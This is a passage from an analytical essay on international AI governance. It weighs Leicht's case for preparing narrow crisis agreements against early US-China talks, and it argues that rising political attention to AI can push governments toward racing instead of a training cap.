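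Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the US sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected those in the lower tiers to fight their placement with threats and top-level meetings. India and much of Europe hardly fought theirs, which he takes as evidence that their diplomats had not understood what was at stake.

His argument about timing bears most directly on salience. Each time a government starts paying attention to AI, he argues, its priorities change and it reopens what its officials had settled. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, distrusted the compromises they inherited, and nearly let the law fail. On this account, rising political attention can undo an agreement that was made possible by work done out of the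 spotlight.

Leicht therefore wants most of the effort to go into narrow deals that follow a shock, such as an AI-assisted pathogen or a rogue state close to superintelligence. Leaders would make these deals in hurried late-night meetings, so he wants specialists to write short, separable proposals now and keep them "in the drawer". He also wants likely mediators, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn about AI beforehand. He admits that crisis diplomacy can go badly, citing the Treaty of Versailles.

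The best reply is that reacting to a shock only works if governments can still bargain afterwards. If the shock is one country gaining a decisive lead, or an AI that nobody can stop, even a good draft agreement is worthless. Inspectors, chip registers and secure channels also take years to put in place, so preparing to react requires some agreement in advance. Conditions have also improved since Leicht wrote. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in May that there would never be a good time for US-China diplomacy on AI, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. Four months later the two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel.

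This reply works better for small steps than for large ones. The channel followed a series of alarming incidents and requires little of either side, much as Leicht would have predicted. Between Singer's article and the September summit, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues saw the two countries moving apart on AI governance (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Leicht's forecast still looks right for a cap on training. His advice to prepare drafts is sound either way, and it doesn't require giving up on early talks.

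### Attention that feeds the race

More concern about AI can also increase support for racing, as Sputnik did for missiles. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China was paying close attention to AI, and it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI rather than a treaty.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* measures the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so attention that raises both may not lead to a deal. Suppose a government puts the cost of catastrophe at twice the value of winning, just enough for a mutual pause between equals. A year of alarming news then raises its estimate of that cost by half but doubles its estimate of the value of winning. The cost is now only 1.5 times the value of winning, below the threshold of 1.6, so the government races even though it fears AI more than before. Certainty has a similar effect, since the table's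 thresholds are higher when leaders have little doubt that superintelligence is possible.

What people hear about AI therefore matters as much as how often they hear it. Warnings that nobody can control superintelligence make catastrophe seem worse, while warnings that China will control it make winning seem more valuable. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, because a frightened rival might attack. He doubts that Washington could follow this advice, since AI companies have strong reasons to impress investors and are heard more than the government.

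Small deals need little political attention and may go better without it. A cap on training needs more, because legislators will not pass the necessary laws or accept foreign inspectors for a danger they give little weight. Even with that attention, distrust could prevent a cap. Under Kennedy and Khrushchev, the United States and the Soviet Union each named the number of yearly inspections they would accept but could not agree, so historians can show that distrust stopped a complete nuclear test ban. Nothing public shows that either government in the 2026 AI talks has named terms for inspections, so there is no similar evidence yet about AI. If more attention led them to name terms, they could still fail to agree on how many inspections to allow each year.
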